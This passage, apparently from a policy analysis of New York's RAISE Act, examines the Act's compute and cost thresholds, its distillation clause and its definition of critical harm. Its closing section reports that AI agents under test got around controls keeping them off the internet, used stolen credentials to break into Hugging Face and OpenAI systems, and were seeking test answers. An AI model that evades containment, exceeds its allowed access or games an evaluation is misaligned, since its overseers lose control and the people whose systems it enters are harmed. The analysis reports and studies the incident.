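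Whether this drift was good depends on the purpose of the cost test. The drift kept the act aimed at rich companies without amendment, and the bill gave no official the power to change either threshold. But a model does not become less dangerous when computing gets cheaper. If a model trained with 3×10^26 operations warranted a safety plan in 2025, when it cost some $300 million or $400 million, it is hard to see why an equally capable one should need none in 2030 because the price had fallen to $90 million. The best answer is that larger models would be the main worry by then, and defenders would have had five years to prepare for the older kind.

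### Who had crossed the line

Two weeks before the vote, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 operations. The institute's list of individual models from the middle of that year has only two with estimates over the line:

- Grok 3, at 4.6×10^26, an estimate that Epoch AI classes as high-precision. At the rates for Grok 4, such a run would have cost around $450 million.
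- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5×10^26, which it classes as speculative. It thought the true figure probably lay between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26, so Anthropic could have been on either side.

Eight of the 33 models have no figure, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the companies had disclosed too little.

OpenAI was probably a large developer when the bill passed, but the evidence conflicts. Epoch AI's list gives GPT-4.5 only 6.4×10^25 operations, which would leave it outside the act. Epoch AI marks that figure as low-precision. When a company discloses little, it estimates operations from benchmark scores, and those estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An underestimate of that size would put GPT-4.5 over the threshold. In its study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI instead estimates that between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s were used for the model for 90 to 165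 days. Even the lowest combination comes to 86 million chip-hours. That is 1.2×10^26 operations at 4×10^14 operations a second per chip, and $130 million at $1.50 an hour, so the model passes both tests. Epoch AI considered its evidence about the hardware better than its evidence about operations.

Nobody outside the companies could have been sure which developers the June 2025 text covered, and it had no register of large developers. The state would have learned that a company considered itself covered when the company sent in a safety plan, and a company that decided it was not covered would have sent nothing. The later rewrite of the act requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services, which publishes a list of those that have filed.

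In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, its best model at the time. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5's final training run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's total spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The final run used less because researchers had found post-training methods that let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get equal results for $20 million and $2 million.

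That is a drop from twice the act's cost threshold to about a fifth of it. The figures are rough, and GPT-5 may have cost well over $22 million, but it could easily have fallen outside the definition of a frontier model. If so, OpenAI would have been a large developer because of GPT-4.5 but would have had no duty under the article to write a safety plan for GPT-5, its newer and better model, unless GPT-5 counted as a distilled model. Spending more on training also didn't guarantee a better product. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

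Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary and OpenAI's next flagship to use more computing than GPT-4.5. There is little public information about what happened next. In 2026, more than a year after a period when the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, Epoch AI's summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Companies may have trained larger models without disclosing enough for anyone to estimate their size.

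Epoch AI's middle projection was that the number of notable models above 10^26 operations would grow from about ten by 2026 to about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its cautious and aggressive scenarios for 2030 gave 61 and 528. The projections count models, of which one company may train several, and don't account for cost. Epoch AI warned that regulators using such a threshold would have to handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. New York's cost test would have automatically reduced the number of covered models somewhat, but by excluding large models that were cheap to train.

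### The 9,000 startups

The Chamber of Progress called the bill an eviction notice for 9,000 New York AI startups. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology companies, said it would impose heavy compliance burdens on companies, "especially startups and smaller companies". American Innovators Network's *Protect New York’s Tech Economy* warned it would "crush small startups".

This is wrong as a claim about legal duties, as the opponents' own numbers show. In a letter to legislative leaders, printed in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025), New York investors counted over 2,000 AI startups in the city and over $27 billion of investment in the city's AI companies since 2019. (The 9,000 figure may cover the whole state or use a looser definition of an AI startup.) That is an average of about $13.5 million per startup over more than five years,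 and one qualifying training run would have cost more than seven times as much. Some companies have much more money than the average, but none of the developers on Epoch AI's list has its headquarters in New York, and that list starts at a tenth of the act's computing threshold.

Some defenders overstated the bill's protection for startups. The Decoder wrote that startups would be exempt, but the bill had no such exemption. xAI was less than two years old when it released Grok 3, and it would have counted as a large developer. Ordinary startups would have fallen outside the bill because they lacked the money to meet its cost test.

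The AI Alliance made the serious version of the argument, which concerns indirect harm. It said that many startups depend on models that large developers publish for free. If those developers feared liability in New York, they might stop publishing their best models or forbid New York companies to use them, and the startups would have to pay for an alternative or use an outdated one. Developers do have an incentive to do this, because a company that gives its model away loses no revenue by excluding the state, while one that sells access loses customers. Even a small legal risk might therefore be enough.

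Even so, the free models that startups were using in June 2025 were below the act's computing threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 3.8×10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1-405B, one of the largest of them, and puts Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training, at 5.2×10^25. A developer could publish either without becoming subject to the act, unless it had distilled the model from a larger one. The alliance was worried about the next generation of open models. Both sides could only guess whether developers would have withheld those models from New York, because the deployment ban and the duty to have safeguards never applied to any such release.

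### Counting revenue or research spending instead

The AI Alliance also attacked the operations test itself, calling the number arbitrary and "a bad proxy for actual risk" because efficient small models were already competing with the largest ones. GPT-5 was a good example two months later. In the test's defence, training computing does correlate with performance, and a developer has a rough number before a run starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. The test only had to identify which companies should write a plan and look for dangers. But missing a small, dangerous model was a worse mistake than including a large, harmless one, because the act then did nothing about the danger, whereas the harmless model's developer only had some extra paperwork.

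An alternative test could have counted all of a company's spending on research computing. It would have covered OpenAI however the company divided its budget between GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and experiments. It would also have covered developers earlier. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023, when its models were trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, though the spending figure presumably includes serving customers.

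Research computing has no standard definition. To reach its figure for OpenAI, Epoch AI had to combine $3 billion for "training" with $1 billion of "research" costs spread over several years, which it guessed meant two. It also acknowledged that it did not know how OpenAI separated the categories. If a law defined the term, companies would have a reason to classify their spending to suit the definition. A fixed dollar threshold would also become outdated quickly, since Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter by the third quarter of 2026.

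The 2026 rewrite uses a revenue test. It defines a "large frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* specifies that this means revenue in the preceding calendar year. Revenue is easier to verify than a notional computing bill because companies already keep accounts for tax and for investors. It is also a fair guide to who can afford a compliance department. Counting affiliates matters because a small laboratory inside a large corporation can draw on the parent's money.

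Revenue is a worse guide to danger than either the amount of computing or spending on it. A company with $2 billion from investors and no product could train a model with ten times the threshold amount of computing and remain below the revenue threshold. According to Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, the legislature's version used computing spending because most AI developers did not yet have significant revenue. The revenue test also lags behind a developer's growth. A developer that earned $50 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not be a large frontier developer until 2028, and AI companies have grown about that fast.

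The rewrite softens this with a lower tier. A developer that passes 10^26 operations but falls short of the revenue threshold still has to publish a transparency report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, as Gluck explains. Only the larger companies must also write and follow a full safety framework. Neither tier has a minimum cost. The invented company with a $90 million run of 2×10^26 operations and the one with two models at $60 million each had no duties under the June 2025 text, but both would have some under the new law. The company with the $150 million run would drop from the full set of duties to the lower tier if its revenue was under $500 million.

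Under the June 2025 text, falling computing prices would have released companies from the act. Under the rewrite, they bring more companies in, because a modest firm will one day be able to afford 10^26 operations. The American Innovators Network, in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, thanked Hochul for amendments that recognised "the unique needs of Little Tech". Those amendments removed the safety plan requirement and the deployment ban for startups with large computing budgets and few customers, but they created duties that the original bill did not impose on startups that can train a very large model cheaply.

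## When a distilled model counted as a frontier model

Under the June 2025 text, a model that cost far less than $100 million to train could still count as a frontier model if a developer had spent more than $5 million distilling it from a full-size frontier model. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, a podcast interview from May 2025, Bores said the clause was largely a response to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheaply trained models had startled the industry that winter. But the clause would mostly have applied to the smaller products of companies that were already covered, and a company in DeepSeek's position would probably have had no duties under the act.

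### How distillation works

Distillation uses one model, called the teacher, to train another, called the student. Google researchers developed the original method in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026).

In the original method, the student learns from the probabilities a teacher assigns to every word in its vocabulary. After "The capital of Australia is", ordinary training text supplies one word, Canberra, while a teacher might assign 90% to Canberra, 7% to Sydney and almost nothing to "banana". The developer adjusts the student's weights until its probabilities come close to the teacher's. Because each example also shows which wrong answers are nearly right, the student can learn from fewer examples.

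This requires access to the teacher's probabilities, and customers of a commercial model generally see little more than its finished text. One common form of distillation today needs only that text. A developer sends the teacher many prompts, such as programming problems, stores the replies, discards the bad ones and trains the student to reproduce the rest. Anyone who can buy access to a model can do this without seeing its weights.

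Developers distil their own models mainly to make cheaper products. A model uses its weights to calculate every word it produces, so a model with a tenth of the weights needs very roughly a tenth of the computing for each reply. The developer pays for the distillation once and saves money on every reply. Google distils its fast, inexpensive Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and MultiState mentions OpenAI's o3-mini as another example. Academics also distil commercial models for research, and Toner says that people largely accept this so long as the result won't compete with the original.

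A small model with a large model's abilities is a safety concern because it runs on fewer chips, so more people could use a stolen or published copy. If a rival distilled it from the large model, it may also lack that model's safeguards, since a company that wants useful answers has little reason to collect refusals.

### What the definition left out

The June 2025 text printed by the New York State Senate defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". The smaller model counted as a frontier model only if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million and the larger model was a full-size frontier model, trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million.

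Both forms of distillation described above are supervised learning, in which a developer pairs each input with the answer that the model should give. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the training program makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A developer that used a large model only to score a small model's answers could have argued that it had not distilled anything, because the small model had no answers to copy. The argument would have been weaker if the developer had distilled the small model first and then improved it by reinforcement learning, since distillation had still helped to produce the model.

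**A smaller student.** The distillation clause covered only a student smaller than the model it copied, but the bill did not say how to measure size. The natural measure is the number of weights, which would exclude a student the same size as the rival's model, however close the copy. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for any one word, so a model can have more weights than another and still be cheaper to run. Companies also rarely publish the number of weights in their best commercial models, so a company copying a rival's model might not have known whether its student was smaller.

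A distilled model counted only if its teacher was a full-size frontier model. If a laboratory distilled a large model into a medium one, and then the medium one into a small one, the medium model met the definition but the small one did not, unless it had also learned from the large model's output. The condition also excluded students of some leading models. Grok 3 was the only model that Epoch AI confidently placed above 10^26 operations when the bill passed, so o3-mini may not have qualified, although it was the kind of product the clause described.

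The requirement that a distilled model have capabilities similar to its teacher's was the vaguest condition, since the bill named no test or set of skills. It plainly excluded a model much weaker than its teacher, but it was harder to apply to one that matched the teacher at programming and fell well behind in science. Bores spoke of performance "as broad" as the original's, which suggests that a specialised model would not have counted. That would have left a gap in a law about mass casualties, because a small model that matched its teacher only in virology might be more worrying than one that matched it in everything else.

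Another question is whether a student model counted if it was better than its teacher. GPT-5 probably took less computing to train than GPT-4.5 and was a better model. If it was also smaller, and OpenAI had trained it partly on GPT-4.5's output, OpenAI could have argued that "similar or equivalent" capabilities did not include superior ones. A court would probably have answered that a model able to do everything its teacher could do had similar capabilities. OpenAI has not disclosed enough for outsiders to know whether GPT-5 met both conditions.

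**The computing had to cost more than $5 million.** As with full-size models, this covered only the final training run, at published cloud prices. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys 2.5 million chip-hours. At the two chip speeds used earlier, that is between 3.6×10^24 and 5×10^24 operations, or at most a twentieth of 10^26. The computing that the teacher used to write the training data probably did not count, because it was not part of the student's training run.

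The wording left it unclear whether a student model's compute cost included earlier training on ordinary text. Suppose a developer spent $20 million training a small model on text from the web and another $2 million training it on a teacher's answers. The definition refers to the compute cost "for such model", which favours counting all $22 million. In the interview, which was about an earlier print, Bores spoke of spending $5 million "in that process", which would mean counting only the $2 million. On his reading, a developer could have kept many students out of the act by doing most of the training before using the teacher's answers.

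The definition also set no minimum share of training data that had to come from the teacher. Read literally, it covered a student trained on a modest number of the teacher's answers among trillions of words of ordinary text, provided the student ended up with similar capabilities. But the definition referred to "applying" distillation to a frontier model, which implies a deliberate act, so a developer that had merely collected some AI-written pages from the web would have had a good defence.

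### How the $5 million line moved

The New York State Senate's first print of the bill set no minimum cost for distilled models. Any model distilled from a full-size frontier model counted as a frontier model itself, even if it had cost $50,000. The $5 million threshold was instead in the definition of a large developer, which had to have trained at least one frontier model costing more than that and spent over $100 million on frontier models in total. Print A kept the threshold there, and print B moved it three days before the vote.

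The $5 million threshold had almost no effect in its old place. Any company with a full-size frontier model was already far above it. The threshold could exclude only a company that had spent over $100 million on distilled models without spending more than $5 million on any of them, and no such company is likely to exist.

The table shows what the move changed if costs were the same under both prints. This is a simplification, because the first print did not limit compute cost to the final run.

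| Company | Duties for its distilled models under the first print? | Under the June 2025 text? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with a full-size frontier model distils a student for $8 million | Yes | Yes |
| The same laboratory distils a student for $3 million | Yes | No |
| Startup distils another firm's model for $10 million | No | No |
| Firm distils 16 models at $6 million each | No | No |
| Firm distils 17 models at $6 million each | Yes | Yes |
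| Firm distils 40 models at $3 million each | No | No |
| Firm distils one model for $6 million and 200 at $500,000 each | Yes | No |

The laboratory with the $3 million distilled model gained most from Print B. The first print would have applied all of a large developer's duties even to its cheapest distilled model. Print B removed those duties for distilled models that cost $5 million or less.

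That relief made sense for minor variants, which a laboratory may produce in large numbers. However, the price of training a student is a poor guide to its danger, because the expensive training was done on the teacher. If a laboratory reproduced most of a dangerous model's abilities for $4 million, the article would have covered the teacher but not the student. The teacher's protocol would not reliably have filled the gap. It had to describe tests of whether the teacher could be used to create another *frontier model* in a way that increased the risk, but a $4 million student would not have counted as a frontier model. The protocol also had to cover misuse and modification, which might have included distillation by a customer, though less directly.

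The extra work for the expensive students that remained covered was probably modest. The definition did not prevent a developer from writing one protocol for a teacher and all its students, though the developer would still have had to test each covered student and keep the results.

### Did it catch small companies?

Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Bores, predicted that people would pick the distillation clause apart more than almost any other part of the bill. A startup that spent $10 million distilling another firm's model had trained a frontier model, but it was $90 million short of the spending threshold for any duties, although the clause was easy to misread as a burden on small companies.

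Bores gave the example of a company that makes 20 distilled models at $5 million each. Strictly, each model had to cost more than $5 million and the total had to exceed $100 million, so the 20 models would have had to cost slightly more than he said. No company would have needed more than 20 qualifying models to pass $100 million, but few startups have the money for that many. Labenz compared the threshold with a research project he had contributed to, in which fine-tuning an OpenAI model on 6,000 examples of insecure code cost about $25 and drastically changed its behaviour.

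Some summaries of the bill may have added to the fear. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) describes the cost test as $100 million for an ordinary model "or more than $5 million" for a distilled one, without mentioning the $100 million total in that passage. A founder who read only that would reasonably have concluded that one $6 million project was enough to be covered. Cooley, describing the 2025 law after the rewrite, puts the $5 million threshold in the definition of a large developer, where it was before print B moved it.

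The AI Alliance warned of obligations on startups that build AI "derived from" frontier models, but as Encode pointed out, no startup below the $100 million threshold had such obligations. The alliance had a better argument about the developers whose models others distill. Its campaign page says a covered open-source developer would have to assess and mitigate every potential risk of any smaller model distilled from its own, which it calls impossible. The duty covered only distilled models that were themselves frontier models, and it required a testing procedure, not a guarantee about each model. But the developer did have to consider what others might make from its model.

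### Did copycats escape?

Bores did not want the law to apply to the first companies to build a powerful model but not to those, especially overseas, that copied it and created similar risks. When Labenz asked what would be lost by deleting the clause, Bores said the bill would then not cover anything like DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's V3 was the obvious test case. MultiState noted in June 2025 that OpenAI had accused the company of training its model on ChatGPT's output. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *DeepSeek, Distillation, and AI IP Theft* described DeepSeek's use of American companies' models as unconfirmed, though some people thought it likely. Bores assumed that V3 was distilled from OpenAI's o1 but said the bill still would not cover it, because training o1 had taken fewer than 10^26 operations. He expected the bill to cover a future DeepSeek model, because the model it was distilled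 from would exceed that threshold.

Labenz recalled that DeepSeek had given a training cost of about $6 million for V3. With a qualifying teacher, V3 would have been about $1 million over the threshold for a distilled model to count as a frontier model. Even then, DeepSeek would have had to train 17 such models before it needed a safety plan for any of them. Bores stressed in the same interview that the bill did not apply to anyone who had spent less than $100 million on training, which is hard to reconcile with his hope of covering the next DeepSeek. The bill would have covered a company that distilled another's model only if the company had also spent heavily on frontier models.

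DeepSeek surely spent far more than $6 million altogether, but only final training runs counted towards the total. Bores thought an app available in New York would connect such a company closely enough to the state for the act to apply.

By 2026 American companies had more evidence of copying. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published information about what they called distillation attacks by Chinese firms, and Toner summarised their statements for the Senate committee in April. Anthropic gave the most detail, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax and counting more than 16 million exchanges, through over 24,000 accounts, that it judged to be attempts at distillation. All three American companies considered such distillation a breach of their terms of service.

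These accusations come from competitors, who also did the counting. Toner still thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but she is much less sure how much it helps them and thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. The amount of data involved partly supports her caution. If each of the 16 million replies had run to 1,000 words, the total would be 16 billion words, less than 1% of the multi-trillion-word collections that she says developers use for frontier models. However, a small amount of very good data can still matter a great deal, particularly late in training.

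A mixture of this kind would have been awkward under New York's clause. The attorney general would have had to show that a foreign company's model was smaller than its teacher and had learned from it, that the teacher was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that the company had spent over $100 million on models of this sort. The American laboratory could have supplied its account logs and the teacher's operation count, but only the foreign company would have known what it had trained on and how much it had spent.

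The fears about startups and copycats were difficult to address together because both depended on the $100 million total. The bill counted only spending, so it did not distinguish a startup that distils a rival's model for $10 million from a foreign firm that does it for $6 million. A total low enough to cover the foreign firm would also have covered the startup. Legislators could have avoided this by covering distilled models based on their capabilities, or by treating distillation without permission from the teacher model's developer differently. The bill did neither, which in effect protected the startup.

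Federal officials have since treated copying as theft. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) reports that on 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill to list publicly those responsible for distillation attacks and authorise sanctions against them. The White House issued a memorandum on the subject the next day. These measures would punish a company for copying a model. New York's clause did not forbid copying, but it would have required a copier that met the spending total to publish a safety plan and hold back a dangerous model.

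### What the rewrite did with the clause

Neither California's SB 53 nor the 2026 rewrite has a distillation clause. The rewritten definition of a frontier model follows California's, as Cooley notes.

The clause was already missing from the proposal that Governor Hochul sent to legislators in December 2025. One person who had seen the proposal told Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, "They just let China off the hook," but the June 2025 text did not cover a company distilling models for $6 million each. Losing the clause made more difference to the American laboratories. Under the June 2025 text, they needed a protocol for an $8 million model distilled from a full-size frontier model. Under the rewrite, the distilled model is covered only if its own training passes 10^26 operations, which a fast, cheap product often won't do.

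Some small models may still be covered, because the New York State Assembly's text of the rewrite counts the computing used for later modifications as well as for the original training run. A student trained from fresh weights on a teacher's answers is a new model, so the teacher's operations probably do not count towards its total. But a developer can also make a small model by removing weights from a large one and training what remains. The state could argue that this is a modified version of the large model, so the large model's 10^26 operations count towards its total.

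The new office in the Department of Financial Services may propose changes to the law in its annual reports, which begin in 2028. It could recommend restoring a distillation clause, but the legislature would have to pass the change.

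## What counted as critical harm, and when a developer was answerable for it

Most of a covered developer's duties, from the safety plan to the incident reports, depended on the definition of "critical harm". That definition was narrower than most opponents acknowledged, and it determines whether they were right in their frequent complaint that developers would be held responsible for whatever strangers did with their models.

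### The size of the harm and the developer's part in it

Under the June 2025 text printed by the New York State Senate, critical harm required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property". An attack that badly injured 90 people and caused $900 million in damages would not have qualified, because it met neither minimum and the bill did not let the state combine them. The bill did not define a serious injury.

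The June 2025 bill did not require the harm to come from one event. A model that stole $10,000 from each of 100,000 people over a year would have reached the $1 billion threshold. It was also unclear whether a fall in share prices counted, such as a $50 billion company losing 2% of its market value, or $1 billion, after an attack. The 2026 rewrite, which the New York State Senate also publishes, settles both points in developers' favour by requiring the harm to arise from a single incident and excluding losses in the value of equity. It is stricter on casualties, lowering the threshold to more than 50 people.

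The developer's "use, storage, or release" of a frontier model had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm. Use included running a model inside the company. Storage mattered if someone stole the weights from a badly protected server. Release covered both commercial products and publicly downloadable weights. The words "materially enabled" extended the definition to a developer that supplied the means but did none of the damage itself, though trivial help would not have been enough.

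### Weapons, or crimes by a model acting alone

The harm also had to come about in one of two ways. The first was through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, whether a person or a model was in charge. The second was through a model acting with no meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime under New York's penal law if a human did it. The crime had to be one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and soliciting or aiding such a crime also counted.

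A model's conduct had to meet both conditions. If a criminal group used a model to find weaknesses in a bank's systems, then picked the targets and ordered an attack that cost the bank $1 billion, the result would not have been critical harm. The attack would have been a crime, and the model may have made it possible, but people directed it. If a model running an electricity grid without supervision made an ordinary mistake that caused a $2 billion blackout, that would not have counted either. No human intervened, but an engineer who made the same honest mistake would have committed no crime. The pollster who found 84% support for the bill had used disruption of the power grid to illustrate the risks it covered, but only some disruptions would have qualified.

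The phrase "no meaningful human intervention" is hard to apply when, for example, a person types one instruction and leaves an AI agent (a program that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps) to work for a month. The state could argue that nobody intervened after the start, while the developer could argue that the person's choice of target was the most meaningful intervention. The bill's first print, in the New York State Senate's copy, used the looser phrase "limited human intervention", which would have easily covered this case.

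A court would probably have treated a fraudster's instructions to a chatbot as human intervention. The state could have relied on the words about aiding a crime to argue that the chatbot aided the fraud without human intervention, because it answered automatically and no employee checked its replies. But every chatbot reply is automatic in that sense, so the condition would have excluded almost nothing.

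Because the bill asked what would be a crime "if committed by a human", a court need not decide whether a machine can intend anything. It must still imagine a person with some state of mind, presumably the one that best fits what the model did. The bill's list of mental states also differs slightly from the four in New York's penal law (intention, knowledge, recklessness and criminal negligence). It left out knowledge and referred to gross negligence rather than criminal negligence. A court would probably not have excused a developer because the bill omitted knowledge, since acting knowingly is worse than acting recklessly.

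Some summaries got the definition wrong. IAPP listed weapons, action without human intervention and help with a foreseeable crime as if each were a critical harm, which would make the bill far broader than it was. The law firm Morgan Lewis described the passed bill using wording from the first print, including "limited human intervention". Baker McKenzie, another law firm, gave both conditions correctly.

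### When another person did the harm

A further sentence in the definition dealt with harm inflicted by "an intervening human actor", such as a terrorist who uses a chatbot. That harm did not count as a result of the developer's activities unless all of the following were true:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing it about;
- the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities;
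- a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

Under the first print, it was enough that the developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the person to do the harm. If a chatbot had cut a poisoner's preparations from a year to three months, that alone might have met the test. Print B would also have required the state to show that the developer could have expected someone like him and that reasonable precautions would have stopped or limited him.

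The rule on harm caused by someone other than the developer mattered almost entirely in weapons cases. In other cases, harm counted only if the model acted without meaningful human intervention, so there was seldom another person to blame. One of the few exceptions would be a thief who stole a model and set it loose.

The rule is part of the definition, and the attorney general would normally have had to prove every part of a definition that a case depended on. Baker McKenzie describes the rule under the heading "Legal defense", which suggests instead that the developer would have had to prove that it applied. The separate clause that let a developer blame somebody else is closer to a defence.

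"Probable" is a higher standard than "foreseeable". A developer could argue that because almost no chatbot customer wants to kill a hundred people, such an attack was a possible consequence of release but not a probable one. The state would reply that a court should judge probability across all users together. If one user in ten million tried to make a weapon, a model with 300 million users would have about 30 such users, and an attempt would be almost certain. If courts had preferred the developer's reading, hardly any misuse would have counted, including the kind of biological attack that Gounardes had cited as a reason for the bill.

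| | First print | June 2025 text | 2026 rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | 100 or more | More than 50, in a single incident |
| Developer's activity | Creation, use, storage or release | Use, storage or release | Development, storage, use or deployment |
| Human part in a model's crime | Limited intervention | No meaningful intervention | No meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision |
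| Conduct that counts | Crimes requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Same | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Harm by another person | Developer made it substantially easier or more likely | Substantial factor, foreseeable and preventable | No separate rule |

Unlike either earlier text, the rewrite also covers a model that does the harm by evading the control of its developer or user.

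### The complaint about third-party misuse

Nine days before the vote, CCIA (2025) wrote to the Assembly's leaders that the bill would make developers liable for the acts of third parties. The trade group argued that if a mechanic altered a car's engine and it exploded, the mechanic would be liable, not the engine maker. It considered open models the hardest case, because anyone with suitable equipment can run published weights and the developer may never deal with the user. In *NetChoice NY RAISE Act Veto Request*, Hedger (2025) made a similar complaint to the governor about the passed text, writing that nobody holds a software company liable when a criminal writes a fraudulent letter on a word processor.

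Little of this accurately describes print B. Harm by a third party was not in itself a violation. The attorney general could sue only over a developer's own duties. A fraudulent letter was not critical harm, no matter how much money the criminal made from it. The foreseeability condition also ruled out the liability for "unforeseen, creative misuses" that Hedger objected to.

His complaint about uncertainty is stronger. He lists "reasonably foreseeable", "reasonable protections" and "unreasonable risk" as standards that a developer of a general-purpose model cannot apply with confidence. The AI Alliance likewise called foreseeability and preventability "untested concepts". Courts have long used these concepts in cases about accidents and defective products, but applying them to a general-purpose AI model would have been new. A developer also had to apply them in advance, because its safety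 plan concerned the risk of critical harm. It had to judge what people would probably do before they had done anything.

CCIA also objected to a clause in the first print that voided any contract term shifting liability for a violation to users in return for access to the product. It said that open-source licences had contained releases from liability since at least the first GNU General Public License, and that open developers could not function without them. Print B has no such clause. CCIA (2025) nevertheless repeated the complaint in a press release five days after the vote, and CCIA (2026) put it to a Senate committee in January, almost a month after the governor had signed the bill. An article in the National Law Review also described the law as eliminating existing protections.

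The clause would have mattered less than CCIA suggested, because a licence between a developer and a user can't stop the state from suing. At most, it can oblige the user to reimburse the developer for a penalty, and such a promise is worth little from someone who downloaded the model's weights anonymously.

The objection is stronger for open models. A company that runs its own model can watch for dangerous requests, close an account or add a filter after release. A company that has published the weights can do none of this, and users can train the model to stop refusing. It has to take precautions before release, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The state could have gone further and argued that the company should not have published the weights at all, which would have prevented almost any misuse of them. The developer's best reply would have been that the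 rule covered only designs, security measures and safety protocols, and that a decision not to publish is none of these.

CCIA's mechanic example fits this situation poorly because it depends on the alteration surprising the engine maker. A developer that expects many users to remove a model's safeguards is more like a manufacturer that sells an engine knowing that many owners will take out the safety valve.

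The AI Alliance also said on its campaign page that open developers would have to monitor how others used their models and report unauthorised use of released weights within 72 hours. The bill contained no duty to monitor, so a developer that never heard of a misuse had nothing to report. But the bill listed "malicious use" of weights as a reportable event, even where the licence let anyone download them. So an open developer that heard of a serious misuse would have had to tell the state if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

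### A novice makes a pathogen

Suppose a man with no laboratory training spends four months asking a chatbot for help with a dangerous bacterium, then infects 150 people and makes them all seriously ill. That is enough victims to meet the threshold, and because he made a biological weapon, the harm can count even though a human was in control throughout. Whether it does count then depends on the rule about harm caused by someone other than the developer.

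A court would compare the chatbot's help with what the user could have learned elsewhere. The rewritten Act excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, but the June 2025 text did not. Under that text, a model could have been a substantial factor even if every fact it gave the user was in a library, because it also corrected his mistakes and told him which step came next.

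The developer's own tests might be the best evidence that the harm was foreseeable. A company that had warned, as OpenAI did in 2025, that its models were close to being able to help novices with known biological threats could hardly say that nobody expected this. The state would have a strong case that the company could have prevented the harm if the company had no filter for such requests, and a weaker one if the man had evaded a good filter with a new trick.

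Sixty victims would not have met the June 2025 text's threshold for critical harm, although the rewrite's threshold is lower. If the police had arrested him before he infected anyone, there would have been no harm of either kind. But if they had shown the developer his conversations, the developer might have had a safety incident to report, because he had presumably broken its terms of use and had come close to making a weapon with its model.

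### A fraud run by people

A gang could use a model to write messages and imitate the voices of victims' relatives, and take $12,000 from each of 100,000 people, or $1.2 billion in all. The gang chooses the victims, tells the model what to write and collects the money. This would not be critical harm, because no weapon is involved and people are in control, so the question of foreseeability would not arise. The result would be the same even if the developer had known about the gang and done nothing, though other laws might then apply.

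The answer could change if the gang let an agent choose the victims, write the messages and move the money by itself for six months. The parties would then dispute whether anyone had meaningfully intervened, and the developer could argue that the gang was an intervening human actor whose conduct it could not have foreseen. The developer's legal exposure would increase as the criminals delegated more. This fits a law aimed at models that do harm without supervision, though the victims would lose the same money either way.

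### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Neither version of New York's law was in force that month, but the case is a useful test of the June 2025 definitions.

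The agents' conduct closely resembles a crime by a model acting alone. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that the AI used stolen credentials and found ways to reach the internet without human direction. Fortune (2026) reports that it was looking for answers to the test it was taking, and that a Hugging Face employee concluded it "wasn't trying to break things". That motive would not have helped OpenAI much, since a student who breaks into a school office to copy an exam still intends to break in. The test was also a "use" of the model, and the bill's exception for evaluation applied to the definition of deploying a model, not to critical harm.

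However, the damage fell far short of 100 serious injuries or $1 billion, so it was not critical harm. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and reported no effect on its other customer-facing models or data. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories and could read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

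It would very probably have been a reportable safety incident if the main model met the bill's computing and cost thresholds, as its scale suggests it did. The models had acted autonomously, without a user's request, and a technical control had failed badly. The reporting duty also covered unreleased models.

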